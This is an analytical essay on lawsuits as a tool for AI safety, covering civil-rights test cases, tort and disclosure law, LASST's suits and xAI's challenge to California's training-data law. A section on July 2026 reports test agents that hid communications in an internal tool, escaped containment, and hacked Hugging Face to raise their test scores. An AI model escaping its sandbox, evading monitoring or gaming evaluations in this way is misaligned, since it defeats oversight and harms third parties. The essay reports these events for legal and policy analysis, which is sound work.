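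In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. The committee had chosen the passenger, the ticket and the detective, but it had no control over the judges, and Plessy's lawyer had suspected that most of them were hostile. Southern states were already passing segregation laws, and the ruling gave those laws the Court's approval for the next 58 years.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, took a slower route. Its lawyers, led by Charles Hamilton Houston and later by Thurgood Marshall, began in the 1930s with law schools and other graduate programs. These programs involved few students, and because most Southern states had none for Black students, the lawyers could win without asking any court to overrule *Plessy*. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that Missouri had to offer Lloyd Gaines a legal education inside the state. In 1950 it held that a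 new law school Texas had opened for Black students was not equal to the University of Texas, partly because the new school lacked the older one's reputation and influential graduates. After that, it was hard to see how any separate school could be equal. In 1954 the Court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

The order of the cases helped, because a loss over one graduate school would have done much less damage than a loss over every school in the South. But the judges helped too, since Presidents Roosevelt and Truman had appointed all nine justices by 1950.

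The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg doubts that even *Brown* changed much by itself. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he noted that ten years after the ruling, only about 1 percent of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with white children. Then Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and began giving schools large federal grants that they could lose by staying segregated. That share rose to about a third by 1968 and about 90 percent by 1972. Rosenberg concluded that courts rarely produce major social change unless politicians, or others with the means to carry out a ruling, also want it.

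Critics reply that the officials who threatened to withhold the money borrowed their standards from court decisions, and that the Supreme Court itself stopped tolerating delay by school districts in 1968. Both sides agree that the ruling needed the grants, but they disagree about whether Congress would have acted without the ruling.

Climate campaigners have won some lawsuits and lost others with similar aims. The Dutch group Urgenda sued its government in 2013, and the courts ordered the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The country's top court upheld the order in December 2019, and the Netherlands roughly met the target, partly because the pandemic lowered emissions. Urgenda could bring the case because Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of the public. The government had also once planned a 30 percent cut, which made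 it difficult to argue that 25 percent was unreasonable.

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans sued in 2015 to make the federal government draw up a plan to end fossil fuel emissions. In 2020, two of three Ninth Circuit judges accepted that climate change was injuring some of the plaintiffs, but held that no court could order and supervise such a plan. The case ended in 2025 without a trial. Anyone asking a court to make AI development safe has to choose between requesting a single target and letting the government decide how to reach it, as Urgenda did with emissions, and asking a judge to oversee a national policy, as the *Juliana* plaintiffs did.

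### Who is planning cases over AI?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is the group whose concerns are closest to those of AI safety researchers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes it as the first nonprofit of its kind devoted to the safe development of AI. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator.

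LASST had its biggest apparent success without suing anyone. OpenAI began as a charity and later raised money through a company the charity controlled. In 2024 it planned to end that control. LASST helped organize a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October the two attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that the company's directors consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions.

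The group says in its profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, that its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off" the first plan. That is plausible, but the attorneys general had the power to block the plan, and other groups and Elon Musk were also attacking it. If the letters helped, they probably did so by giving the attorneys general a legal argument and public support for using it.

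LASST has also filed or helped with amicus briefs. It worked on one in Musk's suit against OpenAI and on others for virologists and public health experts in litigation over the origins of COVID. In July 2026 it defended California's law on disclosing AI training data against a challenge by xAI, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026).

Tech Justice Law mostly represents injured people. It filed Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, which ended in a private settlement. In May 2026 it joined two other groups in suing OpenAI on behalf of the parents of a young man who died of an overdose after consulting ChatGPT. The same month it published a framework for designing remedies in such cases (Tech Justice Law, *Ensuring AI Safety*). It also filed an amicus brief supporting neither side in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (Tech Justice Law, *Tech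 and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief*, 2026). The Center for Humane Technology says it has helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google and wants to set precedents (*Policy in Action*). None of these injury suits has yet produced an appeals court ruling on AI.

Representing a client limits what a campaigning lawyer can do. The client decides whether to settle, and a grieving parent may reasonably accept money to end the case when the lawyer wants to appeal. A group that sues in its own name avoids this problem, but it has to show that it has itself suffered some loss.

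### Musk's suit and the Hawaii suit

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was purely a charity, and he accused its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of turning it into a business. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year deadline, according to Fortune (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

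The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are an unreliable way to enforce a nonprofit's duties. OpenAI's history supports this. The attorneys general obtained conditions on its restructuring without a trial, while Musk, one of the richest people in the world, went to trial and lost because he had sued too late.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar living in Hawaii, brought a lawsuit closer to *Juliana*. After spending two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an office of AI safety, Hunt asked a federal court in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI adopted safety measures the company had endorsed, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. Hunt claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares). In Scientific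 American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that OpenAI had answered that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the President.

ChatGPT has stayed available in Hawaii, and no court appears to have granted the pause. Hunt cleverly based the request on OpenAI's own promises, much as Urgenda used the Dutch government's old target. But Hunt mostly alleged risks to the whole state, such as lost jobs, and federal courts require plaintiffs to show an injury particular to them.

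### What each legal route requires

A **negligence** claim requires a breach of a duty of care that caused an actual injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers already owe a duty to anyone whom their work foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm or property damage. Courts treat a company's failure to follow common industry safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness, so voluntary standards can acquire legal force. If most developers test whether their models can write computer worms, a developer that skips the test will struggle to justify the omission to a jury.

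As in the suits over shootings, the main obstacle is that a judge may consider the user's own act unforeseeable. Judges use that word flexibly, and some have shielded gunmakers partly because they thought such suits would be socially undesirable. When AI executives publicly warn about misuse, they make it harder for their lawyers to call that misuse unforeseeable.

**Strict liability** lets a plaintiff win without proving carelessness when the harm comes from one of a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care would remove it, how useful the activity is, and how common it is. Training very powerful models might qualify, since few companies do it and the risk may be large. But courts rarely add new activities to this category, and they usually don't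 apply the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. The rule therefore fits a model that escapes during testing better than a released model that somebody misuses.

**Consumer protection.** In these cases, a state usually has to prove only that a company misled the public. Texas joined the states suing OpenAI in October 2026, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But these claims depend on what a company said, so a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less, without making anything safer.

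California's Unfair Competition Law is broader because it covers any unlawful or unfair business practice. But to sue, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and they can win a court order or a refund but not damages.

**Charity law.** A plaintiff must prove that directors diverted charitable assets or abandoned the charity's purpose. Attorneys general can sue, but most members of the public can't. Charity law also applies only to developers with a charity in their corporate structure. Some other developers are public benefit corporations, which commit to a social purpose as well as profit, but in Delaware only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that commitment. LASST found in corporate filings that xAI had quietly stopped being a public benefit corporation.

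**Whistleblower protection.** Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected only employees whose job involves handling the most serious safety incidents. It covers only reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, so someone who goes to a journalist would need protection from another law. The employee must show that reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, which favors the employee.

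**State AI safety laws.** SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report "critical safety incidents". Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The bigger difficulty is the definition of an incident. Three of the four categories require physical harm to have already occurred, according to recommendations the Institute for Law & AI published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer, applies only if the behavior shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An Illinois bill would add independent checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments, and the governor planned to sign it, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

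### Can damages deter a catastrophe?

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the fullest case that lawsuits can improve AI safety. Weil argues that developers will spend too little on reducing the risks they create because other people bear most of them. Negligence law corrects this badly, because a jury can judge whether a company skipped a standard test but can hardly judge whether it should have delayed a model for another year of research. Weil therefore favors strict liability, which leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay if it decides wrongly.

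Strict liability still fails for the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for a million deaths and there may be no courts after a large enough disaster. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages (an extra award on top of compensation) when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one.

Suppose a developer runs a test with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the test costs the public an average of $100 million. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own average loss is only $5 million. Suppose the same test also has a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident that does $2 million of damage. To make the developer bear the other $95 million on average, a court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages after the small accident.

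That is 4,750 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. An award at that limit would be $18 million and would add $180,000 to the average cost of the test. The Court has also let judges consider the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, which leaves some room for Weil's idea, but probably not for an award this large. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil's full proposal would therefore need legislation, which would still face the constitutional objection.

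The calculation also depends on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which nobody knows, and the two sides' experts would disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. A catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first. Causation is hard to prove even in ordinary cases: as van der Merwe and colleagues note, someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that AI was involved. They add that a final judgment can take years. They would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but see liability as a useful backstop because it adapts to new facts and lobbyists can't easily capture hundreds of separate courts.

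People who want to sue before any harm occurs have the hardest task. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* reported lawyers' doubts about such suits in September 2026. A person who fears extinction is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who could only fear surveillance, and has the further difficulty that everyone else faces the same risk.

### The July 2026 break-ins

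A lawsuit over a near miss avoids some of these problems because somebody has suffered an actual loss. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. LASST's account of the breach relies largely on reports by OpenAI and the nonprofit evaluator METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

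OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased model, without the filters that normally stop its models from dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, apart from an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They turned the tool into a hidden message board and, by May 26, had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents soon built another message board. On July 10 and 11, about 700 of them used leaked credentials and a malicious file to get into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for data that would help them score better on the test, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

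Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and found that its models had also broken into other companies' systems. Techdirt explained that Anthropic's case was different because some prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated, when a configuration error meant it wasn't.

| Who could sue over the Hugging Face break-in | For what | Main difficulty | Has anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
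| Hugging Face | Hacking; negligence | Proving OpenAI's knowledge or intent | Not by the end of September |
| Users whose data the agents reached | Negligence; loss of privacy | Showing that they lost something | No known suit |
| Federal prosecutors | The crime of hacking | No person decided to break in | No known charges |
| States | Unfair or deceptive practices | Linking the test to harm to consumers | Eight states cite the incident in wider suits |
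| Nonprofit groups | Unfair competition | Showing a loss of their own | Yes, since September 29 |

Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, without physical damage. That is an obstacle for Hugging Face, even though negligence seems like its natural claim. A company that tests hacking agents without filters ought to keep them contained. Hacking laws cover the cost of investigating a breach, but the federal one requires intentional access. In reporting that Techdirt quotes, a former computer crime litigator doubted that prosecutors would bring charges. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the argument for applying the federal law is reasonable and wants prosecutors to test it. It also wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly let agents break in.

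LASST sued OpenAI on September 29, alleging that the company had violated California's anti-hacking law and so committed an unlawful business practice. Constantin notes that CNBC reported this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

LASST claims it was harmed because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. That argument would probably fail in federal court, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group can't qualify to sue just by spending money to oppose something. California is more permissive. In 2023 its top court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to counter the insurer's policy, and not to prepare for the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that briefing people about dangerous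 AI is LASST's ordinary work, which it would have done even if no one had broken into Hugging Face.

The harder question is whether OpenAI acted knowingly. The California law punishes someone who "knowingly" gains access, or causes it, without permission. Another state law, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but that doesn't prove what people at OpenAI knew. That second law also refers to AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents did nothing directly to LASST.

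To show knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The best evidence may be the two days in July. If people at OpenAI understood on July 5 how the agents had used the tool, restarting the tests looks much worse than being surprised once. The Ninth Circuit's *Perplexity* ruling may also help a little, because it attributed an AI agent's access to the customer using it. OpenAI's test had no customer, so OpenAI itself was the user.

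Even if LASST wins, the suit might change little. One of the orders it requests would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, which is already illegal. With the order in place, OpenAI could be in contempt of court after another break-in, but a judge could not easily use the order to decide how OpenAI should isolate its tests. LASST also seeks no damages, so the suit can't apply the financial pressure that Weil has in mind.

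Hugging Face would have been a better plaintiff on almost every point. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because the company was not acting, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. One plausible reason is that a business built on hosting AI models has little to gain from suing a leading developer. Good test cases can therefore be lost because the injured party never files, as well as through the settlements that Galanter described.

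A much bigger request came on November 12, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and then describes other incidents, including one in which an agent filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the allegedly unlawful practices in the complaint include recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and developing superintelligence.

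This looks more like *Juliana* than *Urgenda*. A judge who granted the freeze would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, supervise several of the world's largest companies, and decide when the danger had passed. California courts are not bound by the federal rule on standing that ended *Juliana*, but a state judge may be reluctant to do this. It would be far easier to grant a request to keep hacking tests physically disconnected from the internet, and to check compliance.

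### Which gains are realistic?

The most likely gain from a planned lawsuit is access to company documents. A plaintiff whose claim survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal records and question executives under oath, even if the plaintiff later loses. Musk lost, but his suit had already made public a deposition in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described writing a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. The Tumbler Ridge families obtained the release of most of the gunwoman's chat logs before any ruling on their claims. For safety researchers, records of which warnings a company received before a test may be more useful than a verdict. Companies can limit what becomes public by asking for secrecy orders or by settling before the records come out.

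Lawsuits can also lead companies to change their products. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, a year after Garcia sued and before she settled. Reporters and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the suits were only part of the cause. These changes protect children who use the products. No lawsuit has yet made a developer change how it contains a model during testing, although a settlement with Hugging Face or a state could include such terms.

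Prompting legislation is about as likely, but harder to steer. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 after Garcia had campaigned for it. But a disaster or scandal can get lawmakers' attention without a lawsuit. The July break-ins led California's governor to order a review of the state's definition of reportable incidents before any court had ruled on the break-ins. A lawsuit adds sworn evidence and a named person whom the law failed, but the resulting statute may go well beyond fixing that person's case, as happened after the Prodigy case.

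An appeals court ruling that developers owe strangers a duty of care while testing models would achieve more than any of these, because it would apply to every developer in the state. It is also less likely to come soon. LASST's suit can't produce one because it depends on a hacking statute. Someone with physical injury or property damage would have to sue for negligence, refuse to settle, take the case to judgment on a full record, and get a published ruling on appeal. Lawyers following the NAACP's method would look for a modest case of that kind, such as one over factory equipment ruined by an escaped agent, before asking a court to rule on catastrophe.

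Pressure from insurers is the least certain benefit of these lawsuits. In principle, an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will inspect developers' precautions and charge careless developers more. Weil would make such insurance compulsory. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been almost none for the worst AI risks. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it, so the first large judgments could drive insurers out of the market unless a legislature requires developers to be covered.

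## What could lawsuits entrench that AI safety advocates would regret?

While nonprofit groups looked for cases to bring against AI developers, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued states that regulate those developers. Its case against California is before the Ninth Circuit, and the ruling could limit what western states can require AI companies to disclose.

### California's training data law

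California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The summary must address 12 topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Developers do not have to release the data or list individual works. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the statute that LASST is using against OpenAI.

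xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that California was forcing it to speak, taking its property and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI could sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). But he found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

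Other developers have less at risk in the suit but would also benefit if xAI won. Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

### Which test applies?

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. How easily a state can compel speech depends on which of three tests judges apply.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favors it here |
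|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than it needs to | Judge Bernal |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |

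The first test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer named Zauderer, who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court held that Ohio could make him add that they might still owe court costs.

xAI has a serious argument that this test should not apply. It set out much of its reasoning in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a dispute over drug prices. xAI argues that *Zauderer* lets a state correct an advertisement that might mislead people, and a company that isn't advertising isn't misleading anyone. If it were enough that consumers would like to know something, a state could make Hermès explain how it picks the customers who may buy a Birkin bag. Brett Kavanaugh had raised the same worry in 2014, when he was an appeals court judge. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the November hearing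 where the state's power to demand information would end.

California has already used disclosure rules to reach political topics. An earlier law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled posts in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that a company would have to reveal, for example, whether it considered a post quoting campus protesters to be hate speech. They also worried, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that a ruling the other way would make "basically any compelled disclosure by any business" commercial speech.

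The trade secret claim looks weaker. California's lawyers note that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

On July 22, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and groups filed an amicus brief for California that compared the summaries to ingredient labels. They argued that commercial speech includes facts a seller would rather hide, such as the health risks of tobacco, and cited Ninth Circuit rulings that had already extended *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertisements. They also gave California reasons to want the information besides helping shoppers. Researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several prominent training datasets, and models sometimes repeat personal information from their training.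 The brief's sharpest criticism is that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February, when the comparison helped xAI's trade secret claim.

The Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech, also sided with the state. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that users need accurate information about these systems both as citizens and as consumers, and that courts should therefore review such laws leniently.

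Under earlier Ninth Circuit rulings, the judges have to place AB 2013 somewhere between *X Corp.* and a 2025 decision that upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. The Oregon law requires manufacturers to report how they set some prices, and the panel applied intermediate scrutiny. Drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and xAI filed a brief supporting them. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's opinion, which they do for about a dozen of the thousands of requests they receive each term (Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (2026)). A separate Ninth Circuit panel heard arguments in January about California's climate disclosure laws, which raise much the same question (Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* (2026)). The rule for AI companies could therefore come from a case about drug prices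 or climate disclosures.

### Why safety reports are at stake

Several states have built their AI safety laws around disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Legislatures could not undo such a ruling by statute, because it would rest on the Constitution.

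SB 53 could survive even if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to every compelled disclosure, because preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason to demand information than helping people choose a chatbot. But the state would have to prove that publishing safety plans reduces the danger and that nothing less intrusive would work, and there is little evidence yet on either point.

A win for California could also make safety disclosure laws harder to defend. Suppose the judges uphold AB 2013 because a training data summary is like an ingredient label. Someone can count the data points in a dataset, but whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a judgment on which experts disagree. To distinguish AB 2013 from the law in *X Corp.*, LASST stresses in its brief that the earlier law would have made companies reveal their opinions and the reasons for their policies.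 A safety plan is full of both, so a developer challenging SB 53 could quote the ruling and argue that safety reports are more like the disclosures in *X Corp.* than like an ingredient label.

California could respond that SB 53 lets each company write its own plan and doesn't tell it what to conclude, and that the risk of a pandemic is a less partisan subject than hate speech. Some of the reporting requirements may also be easier to defend than others. xAI itself distinguished reports made to a government agency, as in the Oregon case, from summaries that a company must publish. If courts accepted that distinction, a duty to report incidents confidentially to officials could survive even if public safety plans did not. The state could also require testing itself, since running a test is conduct, not speech.

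Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor California, and another supporter of the law called xAI's chances "probably pretty low". But if courts applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, companies would have a better basis for suing over each new law, and a suit can delay even a law that eventually survives.

### When opponents of regulation choose the case

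A company that challenges a statute can choose which law to attack, when to sue and which arguments to make, while the state's lawyers have to defend whatever law the company picked. AB 2013 was a good choice for xAI because the law's benefits are modest, and a company can raise the free speech question before any official has enforced the law or anyone can point to a person it protected. Judges will therefore first consider the general question in a case about this law, rather than in one about a developer that hid a dangerous test result.

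On April 9, 2026, xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). Colorado had passed the act in 2024 to make companies guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The U.S. government intervened on xAI's side. An intervenor, unlike an amicus, becomes a party to the case and can usually appeal on its own. If courts held that a state cannot make developers prevent biased output, companies would cite the ruling against a law that made them prevent output about nerve gas. Judges could distinguish the two because the dangers are so different, but the state would have to persuade them.

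xAI chose less well in Minnesota, where it sued over a ban on tools that make realistic fake nude images of people. The law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the challenge (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). But in September a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI appealed. Few laws attract more public sympathy than this one. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has no fondness for Musk or for such apps, still thought the law was badly drafted, so the challenge may have merit that its timing obscured.

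Appeals from California, Colorado and Minnesota go to three different circuits, and a disagreement between any two would make Supreme Court review more likely. A company that wants one national rule against state regulation therefore has reason to sue in several places, even if it loses some of the suits.

### Quieter risks

Safety advocates could also regret rulings in suits that nobody planned as tests of regulation. The AI cases so far fit the pattern of repeat players settling strong claims and fighting weak ones. Character Technologies and Google settled with Megan Garcia, and Anthropic settled over its pirated library. OpenAI fought weaker claims from Mark Walters and Musk and won both cases.

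Four cases are too few to prove much, and Anthropic also had billions of dollars at stake when it settled. But settlements have the same effect on the law whatever the motive. Suppose that half the injury suits against chatbot companies are strong, with a 70 percent chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20 percent chance. If the first appeal came from a random suit, the plaintiff would have a 45 percent chance of winning. If the companies settled every strong suit, that chance would fall to 20 percent. If the plaintiff then lost, the public would see only that the court had rejected the theory.

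Lawsuits can also change what companies mean by safety. A company afraid of damages will work hardest on the harms that lead to suits, currently those from conversations with distressed teenagers. That work is worth doing, but it might take engineers away from containing models during tests, because escapes have so far cost developers very little in court. The company might also add a prominent warning instead of improving the product, since the Georgia judge in Walters's case gave OpenAI credit for its warnings.

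The most worrying possibility is that lawsuits could discourage developers from studying their models' dangers and recording what they find. A developer that studies whether its model can help with an attack creates a document that a plaintiff may later show to a jury. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove carelessness, but they give no such protection to a memo written before it. A cautious lawyer might advise researchers to write less down, or not to run the study. Negligence law gives developers a reason to run it, because skipping a test that competitors run looks careless. Nobody has measured which incentive is stronger at AI companies.

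A sympathetic plaintiff can win on a legal ground that causes problems in other cases. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. Suppose a woman later sues a chatbot company for giving her private conversations to an abusive ex-husband, and the court rules for her by holding that the act does apply. The act's strict limits on who may see the contents of messages would then apply to chatbot conversations. The act lets a company tell officials about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but it has no exception for outside researchers who study how people misuse a model. A company could ask its users to consent, though one that disliked outside scrutiny would have a legal excuse to refuse it.

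### When is it worth filing?

A group deciding whether to bring a test case can start with a simple sum. Call the value of winning 1, and suppose a bad precedent would cost 3, because it would bind other courts and discourage later suits. If p is the chance of winning, filing pays when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means when p is above 75 percent. A group with a 60 percent chance would expect to lose 0.6 by filing, even though it would probably win.

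The chance of winning that the group needs before filing depends on how bad the precedent from a loss would be. If a loss would do as much harm as a win would do good, the group could file at anything above 50 percent. If a loss would do ten times as much harm, it would need 91 percent. A loss on the meaning of a statute usually does less harm than a loss on a constitutional question.

Some failed suits set no precedent. Suppose a case has a 45 percent chance of a good ruling, a 10 percent chance of a bad one, and a 45 percent chance of settling or ending on a technicality. If a bad ruling does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the expected gain is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, so the suit is worth filing. The 75 percent rule applies to the cases that end in a ruling.

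A group with a 60 percent chance can improve its odds in different ways. The table uses invented numbers to show how each one changes the result.

| Choice | Chance of winning | Gain from a win | Cost of a loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File now | 60% | 1 | 3 | −0.60 |
| Wait for better facts | 85% | 1 | 3 | +0.40 |
| Bring a narrower claim | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Use a more favorable court | 80% | 1 | 3 | +0.20 |

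The narrower claim helps mostly because losing it does little harm. A group that asks a court to make one company disconnect its hacking tests from the internet gains less by winning than a group that asks for a freeze on AI development, but if the first group loses, the next group can still ask for something else. LASST improved its odds by suing OpenAI in California, where the rules on who may sue are looser.

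Waiting comes out best in the table, which assumes nobody else will sue. Suppose another plaintiff is likely to bring the same question to court with a weaker case that has a 40 percent chance of winning. The expected result of that case is 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. If that case would otherwise be certain to produce the first ruling, the group does better by getting a ruling in its own case first, even at −0.6. If the group waits and nobody else gets a ruling first, its expected result is +0.4. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of another plaintiff getting the first ruling is below about 56 percent.

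With so many injury suits already pending, that chance is very high for most questions about chatbots. A group can't stop the families from suing, and it has no right to ask them to wait. But filing early doesn't guarantee an early ruling, because a company facing one good case and one bad case can settle the good one. That leaves the group with no precedent and the bad case still headed for appeal. Helping the other plaintiff with evidence, lawyers or an amicus brief may be more useful than racing to file first.

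The same calculation explains xAI's behavior. If the law's supporters are right, xAI will probably lose in the Ninth Circuit. But a win could undo disclosure laws across the country, while a loss would mostly require xAI to publish a summary that it has already published. If a win would help xAI three times as much as a loss would hurt it, suing is worthwhile whenever its chance of winning is above 25 percent. A loss may do more harm than this assumes, because a published opinion applying *Zauderer* to AI would help every state that wants such a law. Companies can accept that risk more easily than safety groups can, since they can also ask Congress to override the states.

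### Limiting the damage

**Choosing the plaintiff and the court** is the remedy that planners control best, but it works only before the case begins. A good plaintiff has suffered the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. For AI safety, a company whose servers were damaged by an escaped agent would be a better plaintiff than a lonely teenager, even if the teenager deserves more sympathy. The judges may still be hostile to a well-chosen plaintiff, as they were in *Plessy*.

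California could ask the Ninth Circuit for a narrow ruling by arguing that xAI loses even under intermediate scrutiny, so the judges needn't decide whether *Zauderer* applies. The judges could also follow Bernal and hold that xAI offered too little evidence. Either ruling would leave the question of safety reports for a case about them. The drawback is uncertainty, since companies could keep suing over each new law. Stating a limit in the opinion itself, as a footnote did in the Buffalo shooting case, also works better than hoping later judges will read a broad opinion narrowly.

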